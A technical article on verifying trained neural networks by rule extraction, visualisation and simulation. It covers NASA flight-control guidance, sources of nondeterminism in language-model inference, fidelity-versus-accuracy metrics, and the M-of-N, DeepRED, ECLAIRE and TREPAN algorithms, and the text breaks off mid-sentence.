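# Reviewing trained neural networks by rule extraction, visualisation and simulation

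## Why reading the code does not show what a network learned

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many small, similar calculations. Programmers write the calculations, and a training procedure uses examples to set the numbers they rely on. Such networks recognise images, help control aircraft and generate text, and somebody usually has to judge whether a network is fit for its job before it goes into service. Reviewers of ordinary software base much of that judgement on the source code. A neural network's source code is short, looks much the same from one network to the next, and contains almost nothing about the behaviour that training produced. Reviewers therefore also examine the trained network by turning its behaviour into rules, picturing its internal numbers, or running it in a simulated environment.

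### Units, weights and training

The building block of a network is the unit, which older texts call a neuron or node. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

$$y = f\left(\sum_k w_k x_k\right)$$

The result *y* is the unit's activation. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), a NASA report on certifying networks for aircraft, describes a flight-control network in which *f* is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve that maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. If a unit has the inputs 1 and 0.5 and the weights 0.8 and −0.6, the sum is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and tanh of 0.5 is about 0.46. If the signs of both weights are reversed, the same line of code returns about −0.46 for the same inputs.

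Engineers arrange units in layers. The input layer holds the raw numbers, such as sensor readings or pixel brightnesses. Each hidden layer takes its inputs from the layer before it, and the output layer gives the result. In a feedforward network the numbers travel only in that direction. With no loop to carry anything over from earlier, the output depends on the present inputs alone, and the same inputs with the same weights ought to give the same output. (Rounding complicates this more than one would expect.)

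A training algorithm sets a network's weights, so no programmer chooses an individual weight for a reason that could be written beside it in the code. Training needs examples with known correct outputs. The algorithm runs these through the network, measures the error, often as the mean of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It usually uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed. The simplest algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error most steeply. The NASA flight-control team used a faster one, Levenberg–Marquardt, which starts out much like gradient descent and, as it nears a minimum, shifts towards Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error. Training can still get stuck in a local minimum,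 a set of weights that gives a lower error than similar sets but a higher error than some very different set.

Some networks stop learning before they enter service, and others keep adjusting their weights in use. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, an experimental controller meant to keep an aircraft flyable after a failure such as a stuck rudder, used a pre-trained network to model the normal aircraft and an online-learning network to track changes in flight. The pre-trained network is much easier to check, because a tester can work out the expected output within an error margin and compare it with the actual output. A finding about the online-learning network describes its weights at the moment of the review, and a few minutes of flight may change them. Mackall and colleagues concentrated on the pre-trained kind and left most of the problem of checking online-learning networks to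 research then under way. They added that, even when the weights are fixed, someone should confirm that they are unaltered after engineers load an old network into a new system.

### What a code review can and cannot establish

Reviewing a network's code is still useful because it can reveal errors that would ruin a well-trained network, such as reading the weights in the wrong order, applying the wrong function or passing on an input in the wrong units. NASA researchers split their network code into modules so that testers could examine how each one worked, whereas earlier practice had treated the whole network as a black box. If a line of code clips the output to a permitted range, a reviewer can also tell from that line alone that no set of weights can push the output outside that range.

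Beyond such limits, the code shows little about what a network learned. Mackall and colleagues write that code verification "pertains to the NN software rather than the training of the NN". A reviewer can confirm that the unit described above multiplies, adds and applies tanh correctly, whether its weights are 0.8 and −0.6 or −0.8 and 0.6. These two versions give opposite outputs, but their code is identical, so reading it does not show which weights suit the job.

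The NASA team checked training at other stages of the review, by examining the training data, the layout of the network, the rule for stopping and the size of the remaining error. However, a low mean squared error does not show that the network has learned adequately over its whole envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and other conditions in which it must work. Badly scaled inputs can also hide an error: if one input runs from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0 to 100,000, the computed error can round to zero and lead the developers to believe that training succeeded. A rule of thumb for the number of training examples needed is to divide the number of weights by the tolerated error, so a network with 500 weights and a tolerated error of 1% would need 50,000 examples. Since the formula does not account for where the examples lie, the team separately required the data to cover the whole domain.

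The sample data that Mackall and colleagues print are instructive on this point. The flight-control network had to reproduce 26 coefficients that describe how the aircraft behaves aerodynamically. For one of them, at Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4 degrees, the training table has 0.000371 at a sideslip of 2 degrees and 0.00093 at 5 degrees. The test table has 0.00065 at 3.5 degrees, which is simply the average of the two. The other test values in the sample also come out, nearly to the last digit, as averages of neighbouring training values. A network that passes on these points has reproduced the table and the straight lines between its entries. That is a sensible thing to want. But if the table itself were wrong, or if the real coefficient did something odd between two entries, the network would pass just the same. (The team had a detailed simulation of the aircraft to draw on, and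 its full test set may have been richer than the sample.)

Nearly two decades later, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a company developing machine learning for aircraft, built the same division into a development process. Conventional aerospace development follows a V, down from requirements to implementation and back up through testing. Their *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W-shaped process, in which engineers verify the learning process in one step and the implemented model, the version that will run, in another. In a paper for the aviation authorities of the Asia-Pacific region, EASA (2026) explains that this is because a machine-learning model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it.

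### Rules, pictures and simulated flights

Rule extraction describes what a network does over a region of inputs. For the coefficient above, a rule might state that if the speed is Mach 0.2, the angle of attack is −4 degrees and the sideslip is between 7.5 and 20 degrees, then the output is negative. An engineer can compare this rule with a written requirement, or with what is known about the aircraft, without examining the weights.

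Visualisation helps show what a network or one of its units responds to. The reviewer might draw the weights as a coloured grid, plot the activations for a set of inputs, or compute a heat map of the parts of a photograph that influenced the output. A heat map could reveal that a network gave the correct label because of a caption in the corner of the photograph, which a count of correct labels would not show.

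Rules and heat maps do not show what happens after the network acts. A flight controller's output moves the aircraft, which changes the controller's next input. A small error may therefore die away over a few seconds, or it may grow. Simulation lets a reviewer find out which, without risking an aircraft.

By 2007, NASA's guidance grouped rule extraction, simulation and visualisation together. The agency's Independent Verification and Validation Facility had contracted the Institute for Scientific Research to work out how to assess adaptive software, at a time when no standard for neural networks existed. *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Taylor, 2005), a book with a 2006 copyright date, introduced the more promising techniques as a first step. The full guide, *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (Pullum,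 Taylor and Darrah, 2007), supplements IEEE Std 1012-1998, the engineering profession's general standard for checking software. Its chapter on adaptive systems gives each of the three techniques its own section, alongside others on hazard analysis, the training set, stability, and monitors that watch a network in operation. The arrangement suggests that each technique contributes to a wider case for safety and that none is expected to be sufficient alone. Some of the thinking came from practice, since Taylor had worked on the flight qualification of the controller that NASA tried on an F-15.

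### What "deterministic" means

A review procedure is deterministic if it gives the same result each time for the same fixed network, inputs and settings, including any random seed. The seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Many review procedures use random numbers. A rule extractor may query the network at randomly sampled inputs, a visualisation may begin from random noise, and a simulated flight may include random gusts. Two reviewers using different seeds can therefore obtain different rules from the same network, and a reviewer who did not record the seed may be unable to reproduce a finding.

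Repeatability makes an audit possible, but it is weak evidence that a result is right. A tester who runs the coefficient network at the same sixteen points every morning will get the same pass each time without learning how the network behaves at any other point. A rule extractor that ignores one of the inputs will ignore it on every run. Mackall and colleagues list repeatability as a separate metric from accuracy and from robustness when something fails.

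Even repeatable output is hard to get from a large language model. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token and the output should be repeatable, the same prompt often produces different text.

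In September 2025, Horace He traced the cause back to the way computers round numbers, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A floating-point number, the usual format for fractions, keeps a limited number of digits, so a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When He's script added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it produced 102 different totals.

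That explains why results can differ, but not why the order of addition would change between two runs of the same prompt. The order changes because a server handles many requests together in a batch, and its low-level routines split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' requests can alter the rounding in the reviewer's. Another common explanation is that graphics processors run thousands of calculations at once and add the results in the unpredictable order in which they finish. Thinking Machines considers this mostly beside the point, because repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives results identical to the last bit, and the calculations that generate a language model's text rarely add numbers in order of arrival.

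Such tiny differences matter when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, because a change in one token can change everything after it. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a version of Qwen3-235B, an openly available language model, and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct.

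The remedy is to make the routines add in the same order whatever the batch size. For a sum over 1,000 elements in the attention step, where the model relates each token to earlier ones, the modified routine always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The usual routine would choose a number of equal pieces to suit the load. With the modified routines, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but processing was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to the attention routine.

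Testing one prompt on one model gives little indication of how often texts will diverge elsewhere, but the mechanism is general. The remedy does not carry over from one machine to another, because a different processor or software version can still change the numbers. An assessor who wants to reproduce a finding therefore has to record the hardware, the software versions and how the server forms batches, as well as the seed. A fault that appears once through a commercial service may not appear on the second try, even if the weights are unchanged. Even when repeated runs give identical answers, those answers can be wrong.

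### Four measures for a set of rules

Extracted rules need their own check, because they are a second model that stands in for the network. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, proposed four measures that researchers still use. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Accuracy is the share on which the rules give the correct answer. Rules are consistent if, when developers retrain the network from scratch and extract rules again, the new rules classify the test inputs as the old ones did. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each, which is a rough proxy because a short rule about an obscure quantity may be harder to follow than a long one about familiar things.

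Fidelity and accuracy can pull against each other, as Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, showed with a short argument. Write $f_R$ for the function that the rules compute, $f_N$ for the network's function and $h$ for the correct one. Over a set of test inputs *x*,

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq h(x)]$$

When the network misclassifies an input, the rules lose accuracy if they repeat the mistake and fidelity if they correct it. If a network classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly, rules with perfect fidelity will also score 90% for accuracy. Rules that correct five of the network's ten mistakes, and otherwise agree with it, will score 95% for both accuracy and fidelity. They are a better replacement for the network but a worse description of it, and the five inputs they misdescribe are among the faults that a reviewer is looking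 for.

Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two aims. In Zhou's view, those who use a network to obtain good rules should not measure fidelity, and those who want to understand the network should not measure accuracy. A safety reviewer has the second aim, but Zhou slightly overstates the case by calling accuracy useless for it. When the rules match the network closely, the network is probably also wrong on the inputs that the rules get wrong, and a reviewer would want to know about those errors.

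Even a fidelity score of 99% on 10,000 test inputs means 100 disagreements between the rules and the network, which may be scattered harmlessly or concentrated in one part of the flight envelope. Only formal verification, a proof that covers every input in a stated region, can rule out disagreements on untested inputs. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) add another measure called completeness, which is the share of inputs to which the rules apply. They reviewed 89 papers, going back to 1988, and found that most of the methods suit shallow networks, which have few hidden layers.

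### What regulators ask for in 2026

Aviation guidance on machine learning was still partly in draft in September 2026. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported plans for a second proposal in 2026 that would add the framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training by reward), symbolic AI, and operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system is for and where its use must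 stop, how they selected and labelled the data, and whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. Applicants should also expect to explain how they will notice declining performance in service, and how they verified that the model is robust and generalises (performs well on inputs absent from its training data). Applicants remain largely free to choose their technique.

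## Extracting rules from weights and internal activations

A decompositional method extracts rules from a network's individual units or layers, then combines them into rules that relate the network's inputs to its output. For one unit with a handful of yes/no inputs, this takes a few minutes by hand. It gets harder with more inputs per unit and, in deep networks, with more layers.

### Rules for a single unit

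Suppose that a unit has four yes/no inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with weights 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and −0.1. It fires, meaning that its output is near 1, when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 3.5. An input that is on adds its weight to the sum, and an input that is off adds nothing. No input reaches 3.5 by itself. However, *a* and *b* together give 4.1, *a* and *c* give 4.0, and *b* and *c* give 3.9. Switching on *d* lowers each of these sums by only 0.1, so *d* never makes a difference. Three rules describe the unit:

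- If *a* and *b*, the unit fires.
- If *a* and *c*, the unit fires.
- If *b* and *c*, the unit fires.

One M-of-N rule can replace all three: the unit fires if at least 2 of *a*, *b* and *c* are on.

Towell and Shavlik (1993) call this the subset method in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. A program tests each input alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and deletes any rule, such as "*a* and *b* and *c*", that a shorter one makes redundant. The three rules above are right for all 16 combinations of the inputs, and confirming this required no test data.

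A unit with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ subsets of inputs to check, because each input can be in a subset or out of it. Four inputs give 16 subsets, 20 give about a million, and 228 (the number in one of Towell and Shavlik's networks) give about 4 × 10⁶⁸. A program can skip many of them, since if *a* and *b* are enough to make the unit fire, there is no need to try *a*, *b* and *c*. But the list of rules it finds can still be too long. If a unit fires when at least 10 of 20 equally weighted inputs are on, describing it takes 184,756 separate "and" rules, or one M-of-N rule.

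Early researchers therefore limited the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule but still obtained more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

The subset method also assumes that units are either fully on or fully off. The activation function in these networks is a smooth curve, the logistic function:

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s\left(\sum_k w_k x_k - \theta\right)}}$$

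Here *θ* is the threshold, which most papers call the bias, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. With *s* = 1, the example unit outputs 0.65 when *a* and *b* are on and 0.20 when only *a* is on, so neither output is close to 0 or 1. With *s* = 5, the outputs are 0.95 and less than 0.001. The flatter the curve, the more signal the next layer receives that the rules leave out.

### The M-of-N algorithm

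Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from networks built by their program KBANN, which turns rules that experts have already written into a network. It creates a unit for each concept and a link with a large weight wherever one concept depends on another. It also adds links with small weights elsewhere so that training can correct the rules. Training usually did not change what the units meant, so the extracted rules could use the experts' names for them.

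The M-of-N algorithm treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable. On the four-input unit it works as follows:

1. **Cluster the weights.** The program repeatedly merges the two closest groups of weights, until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. It puts 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 together and leaves −0.1 by itself.
2. **Average each group.** The inputs *a*, *b* and *c* now all have a weight of 2.0.
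3. **Drop the groups that cannot change the result.** The group of three can contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6. Subtracting 0.1 never moves any of these across 3.5, so the program discards *d*.
4. **Re-optimise the thresholds.** The program freezes the weights and retrains only the thresholds, with *s* set to 5 or more. The example needs no change, since any threshold between 2 and 4 gives the same behaviour.
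5. **Write the rules.** The unit fires if 2.0 times the number of *a*, *b* and *c* that are on exceeds 3.5, which simplifies to "at least 2 of *a*, *b*, *c*".

When several groups remain, one unit may need several rules. Towell and Shavlik describe a unit with a threshold of 10.0, four inputs of weight 5.1 and three of weight 3.5. It fires if two of the 5.1 inputs are on, if one 5.1 input and two 3.5 inputs are on, or if all three 3.5 inputs are on. If simplifying would take more than five rules, the program keeps the weighted sum, which is harder to read.

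The time needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas the subset method's time grows exponentially. However, averaging can change which inputs make the unit fire. If the threshold in the example were 3.95, the original unit would fire for *a* and *b* (4.1) and for *a* and *c* (4.0) but not for *b* and *c* (3.9). After averaging, all three pairs give 4.0, so no threshold can separate them.

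The third step, which removes unimportant groups of inputs, can also go wrong. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by Towell and Shavlik, gives an example in which simple addition is enough to decide. One heavily weighted input and all four lightly weighted ones total 10.5, below the threshold of 10.9, so the light inputs can be removed. More often, the program switches off each group in turn on the training examples and removes any group whose absence never changes whether the unit fires. The rules would therefore omit a group that matters only in situations missing from the training data, although it still affects the network, and a safety reviewer relying on them could miss its effect.

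### What the DNA experiments found

Towell and Shavlik tested the algorithm on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, which are short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. Each example had 57 letters of DNA, coded as 228 yes/no inputs to the network. There were 106 examples, half of them promoters. The rules built into the network came from the biological literature and were so strict that none of the promoters satisfied them. The second problem was to recognise splice junctions, the boundaries between parts of a gene that the cell keeps and parts that it cuts out. For this problem, Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 examples of 60 letters each and 21 textbook rules, which classified 61% of the examples correctly.

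The extracted M-of-N rules were about as accurate on unseen examples as the networks they came from. On promoters, they were clearly more accurate than the subset method and three programs that learned rules without a neural network. Only two of those programs could handle splice junctions, where they were as accurate as the M-of-N rules and the subset method was less accurate. The M-of-N rules' fidelity to the networks, measured on the training examples, was 99% for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for the subset method, which Towell and Shavlik had limited to a few hundred rules.

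Those averages hide something that matters more to a reviewer. On examples that the network got wrong, the M-of-N rules repeated its answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. Anyone who judged the network by its rules would have seen fewer faults than it had. These percentages probably rest on few cases, since a trained network gets most of its training examples right. (The promoter figures also do not quite add up: agreement of 98% where the network was right and 10% where it was wrong cannot average to 99%.)

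The same effect appeared on the MONKS problems, an artificial test with 432 possible figures described by six features such as head shape and jacket colour. Towell and Shavlik built networks from deliberately damaged rules, then counted how many training examples it took before the network, or the rules extracted from it, classified all 432 figures correctly. In all but one of the comparisons they plot, the rules needed fewer examples than the network. They left out seven damaged versions on which the networks failed to learn even their training data. They attribute the effect to chance patterns in the training data, which leave traces in the light links. Extraction removes those links, but the network that goes into service still contains them.

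Extraction reduced a network of about 3,000 links to nine rules. One requires at least two of three particular letters at given positions and forbids certain others, and several still contain weighted sums. Towell and Shavlik call the result "somewhat murky". The extracted rules did show that, after training, the network no longer used a whole group of the original rules, about the twist of the DNA helix. A program that revised the original rules without a network dropped the same group. A biologist could take that as evidence against those rules, and a reviewer could ask whether the network should still be using them.

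The algorithm's main limitation is that it requires a network built from rules. Ordinary training starts from random weights, so the trained weights may not form clear groups, and the hidden units have no names.

### Substituting backwards through a deep network

Hailesilassie (2016) reviewed 14 extraction algorithms in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* and found only one, DeepRED, meant for networks with many hidden layers. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen introduced it in *DeepRED*, extending a method for networks with a single hidden layer. REM-D is a later, optimised version of DeepRED.

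Both methods rely on decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples by applying one test at a time, such as whether a value is above 0.6, and a standard algorithm picks the tests that best separate the classes. Each path from the top of the tree to one of its ends is an if-then rule. Units no longer have to be on or off, because a test can use any cut-off.

The program first runs the training examples through the network and records the activations in every layer. It then grows a tree that predicts the network's output from the activations in the last hidden layer. A path in this tree might give the rule "if unit 3 is above 0.6 and unit 8 is at most 0.2, then the output is A". The program next grows a tree that uses the activations one layer earlier to predict whether unit 3 is above 0.6. It replaces that condition with the new rules and continues backwards until every condition concerns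 an input.

In *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, Al Iqbal (2011) shows the substitution with a small example. Suppose the output is class 1 if *X* is on, or if *Y* is off and *Z* is on. If *X* is on whenever *A* is on and *B* is off, or *A* is off and *C* is on, these two combinations replace *X* in the rule for class 1. Al Iqbal concedes that the fully substituted rules would be as incomprehensible as the network, and passes them through a program that simplifies logical expressions.

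Substitution multiplies rules because a rule applies only when all its conditions hold, so the replacements for each condition must be combined with those for the others. If a rule has three conditions and each has ten replacement rules, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. If each replacement rule has two conditions, each of the 1,000 new rules has six. Substituting through one more layer, again with ten replacements per condition, turns each of these into a million rules, or a billion in total. A program can delete the many combinations that contradict themselves or repeat others, but the worst-case running time is still exponential. REM-D uses a better tree-growing algorithm and saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it has them, but the rules still multiply.

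Unlike the subset method, these methods do not use the weights. They derive rules from activations recorded on examples, so the rules can be wrong wherever the examples are sparse, and each substitution adds the errors of another set of trees. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz retrained the network first to make extraction easier. The resulting rules describe the retrained network, so they support an assessment only if that version goes into service.

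### ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the chain of substitutions by linking each hidden layer directly to the inputs. Their algorithm, ECLAIRE, deals with one hidden layer at a time:

1. It grows a tree that predicts the network's answer from that layer's activations, and turns the tree into rules.
2. For each rule, it notes which training examples satisfy all the conditions together, and grows a second tree that predicts this from the raw inputs.
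3. Each path in the second tree that ends in "yes" becomes a final rule, with the same answer as the rule it replaces.

The algorithm now treats a rule with three conditions as one question, so if the second tree gives ten replacement rules, the result is ten rules instead of 1,000. The layers do not depend on each other, so a computer can process them in parallel, and a deeper network adds rules without multiplying them. The algorithm then pools the rules from all layers and chooses the answer for a new input by majority vote among the rules whose conditions hold.

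The paper proves a bound on the running time. Let *d* be the number of hidden layers, *N* the number of training examples and *m* the largest number of activations in any layer, counting the inputs. If growing one tree takes time proportional to at most $N^{p_n} m^{p_m}$, then ECLAIRE's running time grows no faster than

$$O\left(d\,N^{\max(3,\;p_n+1)}\,m^{p_m}\right)$$

The experiments grow trees with C5.0, which takes time of order *N*²*m*, so the bound becomes *dN*³*m*. The extra factor of *N* arises because a tree grown from *N* examples has at most *N* leaves. Each layer therefore gives at most *N* rules, and each rule needs a second tree that takes time up to order *N*²*m*. Doubling the number of examples can multiply the total time by eight, while doubling the number of layers at most doubles it. By the same reasoning, the number of final rules could reach *dN*², so the time bound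 gives little indication of whether anyone could read them.

### Comparison on six tasks

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D and an improved version of DeepRED, using a 2016 laptop and a limit of six hours per run. Their baseline was a pedagogical method, which ignores the hidden layers and fits a single decision tree to predict the network's outputs from its inputs. All the networks were multilayer perceptrons with two to five hidden layers of 8 to 128 units. In these feedforward networks, each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

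XOR is an artificial task with ten inputs, in which the answer depends on whether exactly one of the first two rounds to 1 and the other eight are irrelevant. Two tasks use the activity of about 1,000 genes to classify breast tumours, one by receptor status (ER-positive or negative) and the other by tissue type (lobular or ductal). MAGIC and MiniBooNE come from particle physics. The Letters task is to identify which of 26 capital letters an image shows from 16 measurements of it. The first table gives fidelity and the number of rules, averaged over five runs.

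| Task | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.1%; 9,150 | 88.2%; 3,337 | 91.4%; 87 | 53.0%; 1 |
| Receptor status | 92.3%; 4,141 | 92.3%; 1,573 | 94.7%; 48 | 93.0%; 22 |
| Tissue type | 89.3%; 599 | 89.4%; 71 | 89.4%; 30 | 89.3%; 13 |
| MAGIC | 81.0%; 5,143 | 81.1%; 3,617 | 87.4%; 396 | 85.4%; 58 |
| MiniBooNE | 86.4%; 263 | 87.3%; 1,183 | 94.6%; 1,485 | 94.1%; 151 |
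| Letters | 4.1%; 16,203 | 4.0%; 13,144 | 55.7%; 1,219 | 60.3%; 468 |

The second table gives time in seconds and memory in gigabytes. The two figures with question marks are doubtful because they do not fit the spread or the description that accompanies them.

| Task | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 391 s; 20.4 | 116 s; 0.8 (?) | 4 s; 0.5 | 0.2 s; 0.3 |
| Receptor status | 329 s; 13.3 | 155 s; 7.3 | 61 s; 9.5 | 21 s; 1.7 |
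| Tissue type | 523 s; 1.8 | 129 s; 11.7 (?) | 54 s; 4.8 | 17 s; 0.3 |
| MAGIC | 708 s; 11.7 | 356 s; 8.5 | 58 s; 1.3 | 3 s; 0.9 |
| MiniBooNE | 3,983 s; 22.4 | 2,981 s; 20.0 | 2,931 s; 3.6 | 87 s; 17.6 |
| Letters | 2,849 s; 46.1 | 1,577 s; 37.9 | 473 s; 2.8 | 5 s; 1.5 |

ECLAIRE matches or beats DeepRED and REM-D on fidelity on every task, and uses fewer rules on all of them except MiniBooNE. MiniBooNE is an exception because of heavy pruning. To finish in time on the larger datasets, the two older methods had to stop splitting their trees very early, and on Letters they did about as well as guessing. The paper's claim that ECLAIRE uses "orders of magnitude" fewer resources holds for XOR, but on MiniBooNE it finished less than a minute ahead of REM-D. All the scores are probably slightly inflated, because the team tried several pruning settings for each method and reported the rule set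 that did best on the test data.

XOR is the best example of why it helps to look inside the network. Neither of the first two inputs predicts the answer without the other, so an algorithm that tests one input at a time finds no useful first test and stops. The hidden layers have already combined the two inputs, and ECLAIRE can start from that combination. Its rules also rarely include the eight irrelevant inputs. Many of the DeepRED and REM-D rules do include them, which might lead a reviewer to suspect a fault the network does not have. Still, ECLAIRE needed 87 rules for a function that four short rules describe exactly, and its rules disagreed with a 96.6% accurate network on about one input in twelve.

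On the other tasks, ECLAIRE had little or no advantage over the single tree. On MiniBooNE, its fidelity was half a percentage point higher, but it produced ten times as many rules and took 34 times as much computing time. On Letters, it did worse than the single tree. Letters has 26 possible answers, so few training examples satisfy any one intermediate rule, and C5.0 performs poorly when positive examples are rare. Adding the raw inputs as one more layer raised fidelity to 64.7%, but required 1,842 rules.

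A high fidelity score can mean little on the tissue-type task, because one type makes up 91.3% of the tumours. A rule that always predicts that type would be correct slightly more often than the network (91.2%) or any of the extracted rule sets. AUC is a better measure here, since guessing scores 50% whatever the mix of classes. The network reached an AUC of 88.4% and ECLAIRE's rules 77.4%, so the rules missed a good part of what the network had learned.

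The older methods also give inconsistent results from run to run. Across five runs on XOR, DeepRED produced an average of 9,150 rules with a standard deviation of 16,010, while ECLAIRE averaged 87 with a standard deviation of 16. The developers of REM-D had suspected that some networks arrange their activations in a less interpretable way than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, two of whom had worked on REM-D, instead attribute the inconsistency to substitution. Small changes in training data can change the trees a lot, and substitution multiplies the rules and, with them, these differences. ECLAIRE's more consistent results on the same tasks support this explanation.

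### Whether a person can review thousands of rules

The 30 and 48 rules for the breast-cancer networks average fewer than three conditions each, and a specialist could go through them in an afternoon. Rule sets for the other tasks are much longer. ECLAIRE was switched to another tree-growing algorithm, CART, to improve its results on Letters. The best version had about 4,800 rules of 12 conditions each and reached a fidelity of 88.8%, which means it disagreed with the network on about one input in nine. Reading the rules once, at a minute per rule, would take 80 hours. They contain some 58,000 conditions, while the network has only about 12,000 weights.

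Reading ECLAIRE's rules one at a time is also not enough, because the rules' combined vote determines the answer. A reviewer may find an alarming rule that others always outvote, or approve every rule and overlook a combination that gives a bad result. Searching the rules by computer is more practical, for instance to find every rule that ignores a particular sensor. The search can find possible problems, but the reviewer has to check each one on the network itself. Some tools, such as Prophecy, try to prove that a rule extracted from a network's activations always holds.

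On MiniBooNE, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues roughly halved the number of rules by giving ECLAIRE half the training examples, and fidelity fell by no more than half a percentage point. Dropping the quarter of intermediate rules with the lowest confidence also did little harm, although an average score can hide the loss of a rule for a rare situation.

Researchers have since extended rule extraction to convolutional networks, which process images, but the rule sets again grow large, especially when the images vary a lot. Extracting rules from large language models is harder still. The biggest networks in the ECLAIRE comparison had about 130,000 weights, whereas the language model in the repeatability test described earlier has 235 billion. A language model also chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and ECLAIRE already had difficulty with 26 letters. Researchers therefore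 currently look for rules that describe single features in a language model's attention layers rather than the whole model. For deep networks in general, Hailesilassie recommended pedagogical methods such as TREPAN, which do not become harder to apply as hidden layers are added because they need only the network's answers.

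## Extracting rules by querying the network

A pedagogical method uses the network to teach a second, readable model, usually a decision tree. The reviewer chooses some inputs, runs the network on each one, and fits the readable model to the recorded outputs. The same program works on any model that returns an output.

For the four-input unit in the previous section, a reviewer could try all 16 inputs and write down an exact table. Most networks have far too many possible inputs for that. A stretch of 57 DNA letters, for example, has about 2 × 10³⁴ possible sequences. The reviewer has to pick a tiny sample, and the extracted rules depend heavily on which inputs are in it.

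### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN, the method that Hailesilassie recommended for deep networks, dates from the mid-1990s. Craven and Shavlik introduced it in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* because ordinary tree-growing programs split the training examples into smaller and smaller groups until they run out of data. One of their datasets has 303 heart patients. After five yes/no tests, a group contains about nine patients on average, which is too few to choose a sixth test reliably. TREPAN therefore makes up more patients and uses the network to label them, which it can do for any number of new inputs.

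The program first replaces the correct label of each training example with the network's answer, because the aim is to copy the network, mistakes included. It then adds one test at a time, always at the end of the branch (the leaf) where a further test could raise fidelity most. For each leaf *n* it computes

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \left(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\right)$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs with 90% fidelity scores 0.04. One that receives 10% with 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so the program splits it first. A leaf that receives one input in a thousand can never score above 0.001, even if the tree is wrong about every input there. Rare situations therefore come last, and the program may reach its size limit before it gets to them.

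Before choosing a test, TREPAN ensures that it has at least 1,000 inputs at the leaf. If nine training examples reach the leaf, it creates the other 991. It draws each value separately from a model of how that value varies in the training data. The model is a table of frequencies for categories, such as types of chest pain, and a smooth curve for continuous quantities, made by centring a small bell curve on every training value and adding the curves up. The new inputs must satisfy the tests higher up the branch. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, raised the minimum to 10,000 inputs and let the program re-estimate the distributions at a leaf if the examples there differ significantly from those further up.

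Each test in the tree can be an M-of-N rule. The program starts with the best single condition and keeps adding conditions, each time either leaving M as it is or raising it by one. On the four-input unit, the search could start with "*a*", move to "2 of *a*, *b*" and then to "2 of *a*, *b*, *c*", a single test that describes the unit completely.

The program stops splitting a leaf when nearly all inputs there seem to get the same answer. If every answer so far has been the same, the number of answers it needs is

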